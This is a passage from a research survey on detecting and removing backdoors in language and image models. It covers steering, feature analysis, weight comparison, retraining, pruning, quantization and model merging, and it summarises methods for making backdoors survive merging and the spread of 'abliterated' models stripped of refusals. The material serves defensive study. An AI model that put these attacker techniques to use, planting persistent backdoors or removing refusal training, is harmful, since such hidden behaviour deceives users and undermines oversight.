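If a probe's direction indicates that a backdoor is active, pushing the model's activity the other way might switch the backdoor off. Steering means adding a fixed amount along a chosen direction while the model runs. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested this approach on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Steering along a direction built from the six questions used in Anthropic's probe study worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

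This result is consistent with the probes' success. Suppose a trigger raises two internal quantities, *a* and *b*, but only *b* affects the output. A probe that reads *a* can detect the trigger perfectly, but lowering *a* would not disable the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely prevented the change of language, and turning them on rarely caused it. Turning off other features, in the stream of information that passes from layer to layer, could suppress the change.

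Steering can also damage normal behaviour. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. A model may still rank the right option first when its writing has become much worse, so evaluations of steering should include open-ended writing.

### Comparing a model with its original version

A defender with a reference model can compare the suspect model against it. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference in the weights is a reason to reject it. But most modified models are supposed to differ. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had altered them so that they stop refusing requests. Their weights all differ from the originals, and the changes could include a backdoor.

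Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original requires separating suspicious changes from expected ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, looking at which passages activate it most and what it adds to the model's output. These comparisons helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours that had been planted in models for research.

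Comparing models can also reduce how much a person has to read. In the Harry Potter experiment, a score based on such a comparison ranked the one relevant text second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The relevant text was a question about the title of the fourth book. It was close to the trigger, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, but would not itself have activated the backdoor, so an auditor would still have had to work out the real trigger.

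### Repairing a model by further training or compression

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, but it did not reliably remove the backdoors from the anchored CIFAR-10 model or the sleeper agents. Distillation from a clean teacher stopped the original triggers of several image backdoors from working, but alternative triggers still worked on most images. Defenders also often have no clean teacher. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that retraining methods take a lot of compute and often need separate tuning for each model.

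A defender who has recovered a trigger can train the model to ignore it, but other triggers may still work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated backdoors in two chat models. Adversarial training on the model's internal activations does not require knowing the trigger. The trainer changes the activations to bring out the bad behaviour, rather than searching for prompts that do so, and trains the model to resist these changes. A targeted version of this method improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested.

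Pruning deletes neurons that seem unnecessary for clean inputs. When Wang and colleagues tried an existing pruning method on a traffic-sign classifier, the classifier's normal performance dropped rapidly. Pruning might work better against the Lazarus edits, because they use neurons that contribute little to normal predictions. Zeng and colleagues note that this makes the neurons candidates for pruning but does not show that a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

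Quantization had mixed results on the TrojanMaxxing models. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that it either leaves a backdoor intact or ruins the model's clean performance, but one of their own results is an exception. When they stored Opus 5.5's edited version of QwenGuard with 4-bit weights, the backdoor stopped working and 98% of the clean answers still matched the original model's. With PaliGemma at 4 bits, the backdoor still succeeded 96% of the time and agreement on clean inputs fell to 74%. A defender who did not know the trigger could not tell whether quantization had removed the backdoor.

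### Merging with clean models

Model merging combines the weights of several models that came from the same pretrained model. Users do it to combine skills cheaply, but it can also weaken a backdoor. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and Δ₁ to Δₙ for the changes that each fine-tuning made, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + λ · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) represent a backdoor as the vector of differences between a backdoored model's weights and those of a clean model trained for the same task. They merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones, using a scaling factor λ of 0.1, which shrank the backdoor vector to a tenth of its original size. A simple backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern is therefore often too weak to work after the merger.

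Some backdoors survive merging, however. An attacker can compute the trigger from the pretrained model so that it exploits a weakness that model already has. The merged models all start from the same pretrained weights and may share this weakness, so adding clean models dilutes the backdoor much less. Pawlak and colleagues also made a fixed-pattern backdoor survive by combining several backdoor vectors and keeping only the weight changes that had the same sign in all of them. Merging with clean models can therefore remove a backdoor that the attacker did not design to survive it, but it is not a dependable repair.

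Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that uses the same arithmetic. The defender plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, in their own model, calculates the backdoor's vector and subtracts it from the merged model. This can weaken an unknown backdoor because the vectors of different backdoors overlap. In their experiments, adding the vector of one backdoor often strengthened another, even when the triggers were in different places. The effect was weaker between backdoors with different target classes or tasks, so the defence may depend on how similar the two backdoors are.

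Subtraction can also remove something the model needs. If the defender's vector is the real backdoor vector plus an error, the error comes out of the weights that serve clean inputs. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that this makes it hard to remove a backdoor by subtraction without losing clean accuracy. Their method adds a protective model instead of subtracting a harmful vector:

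θ′ = θ₀ + (1 − α) · Δ_merged + α · Δ_protective

To make the protective model, the defender uses clean images to search for changes to the model's features that resemble the effect of a trigger. The defender then trains the protective model to give correct answers despite these changes. The value α sets how much of the protective model to mix into the backdoored one. At α = 0 the backdoored model is unchanged, and at α = 1 the protective model replaces it, so the skills that the merger was meant to combine are lost.

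A useful repair needs some value in between, where an ordinary mixture of two models might do neither job well. Zhu and colleagues rely on the observation that, for models fine-tuned from the same starting point, averaging the weights gives roughly the average of the features. They prove that the error in this approximation is at most

α(1 − α) · K · D² / 2

where D is the distance between the two models' weights and K is the largest curvature along the line between them. The error is potentially greatest at α = 0.5 and grows quickly with distance. They therefore train the protective model to resist trigger-like changes along the whole line, so that the defender can choose a small α and preserve more of the clean performance. They report consistent protection both when fine-tuning changes all the weights and when it trains only a small add-on module.
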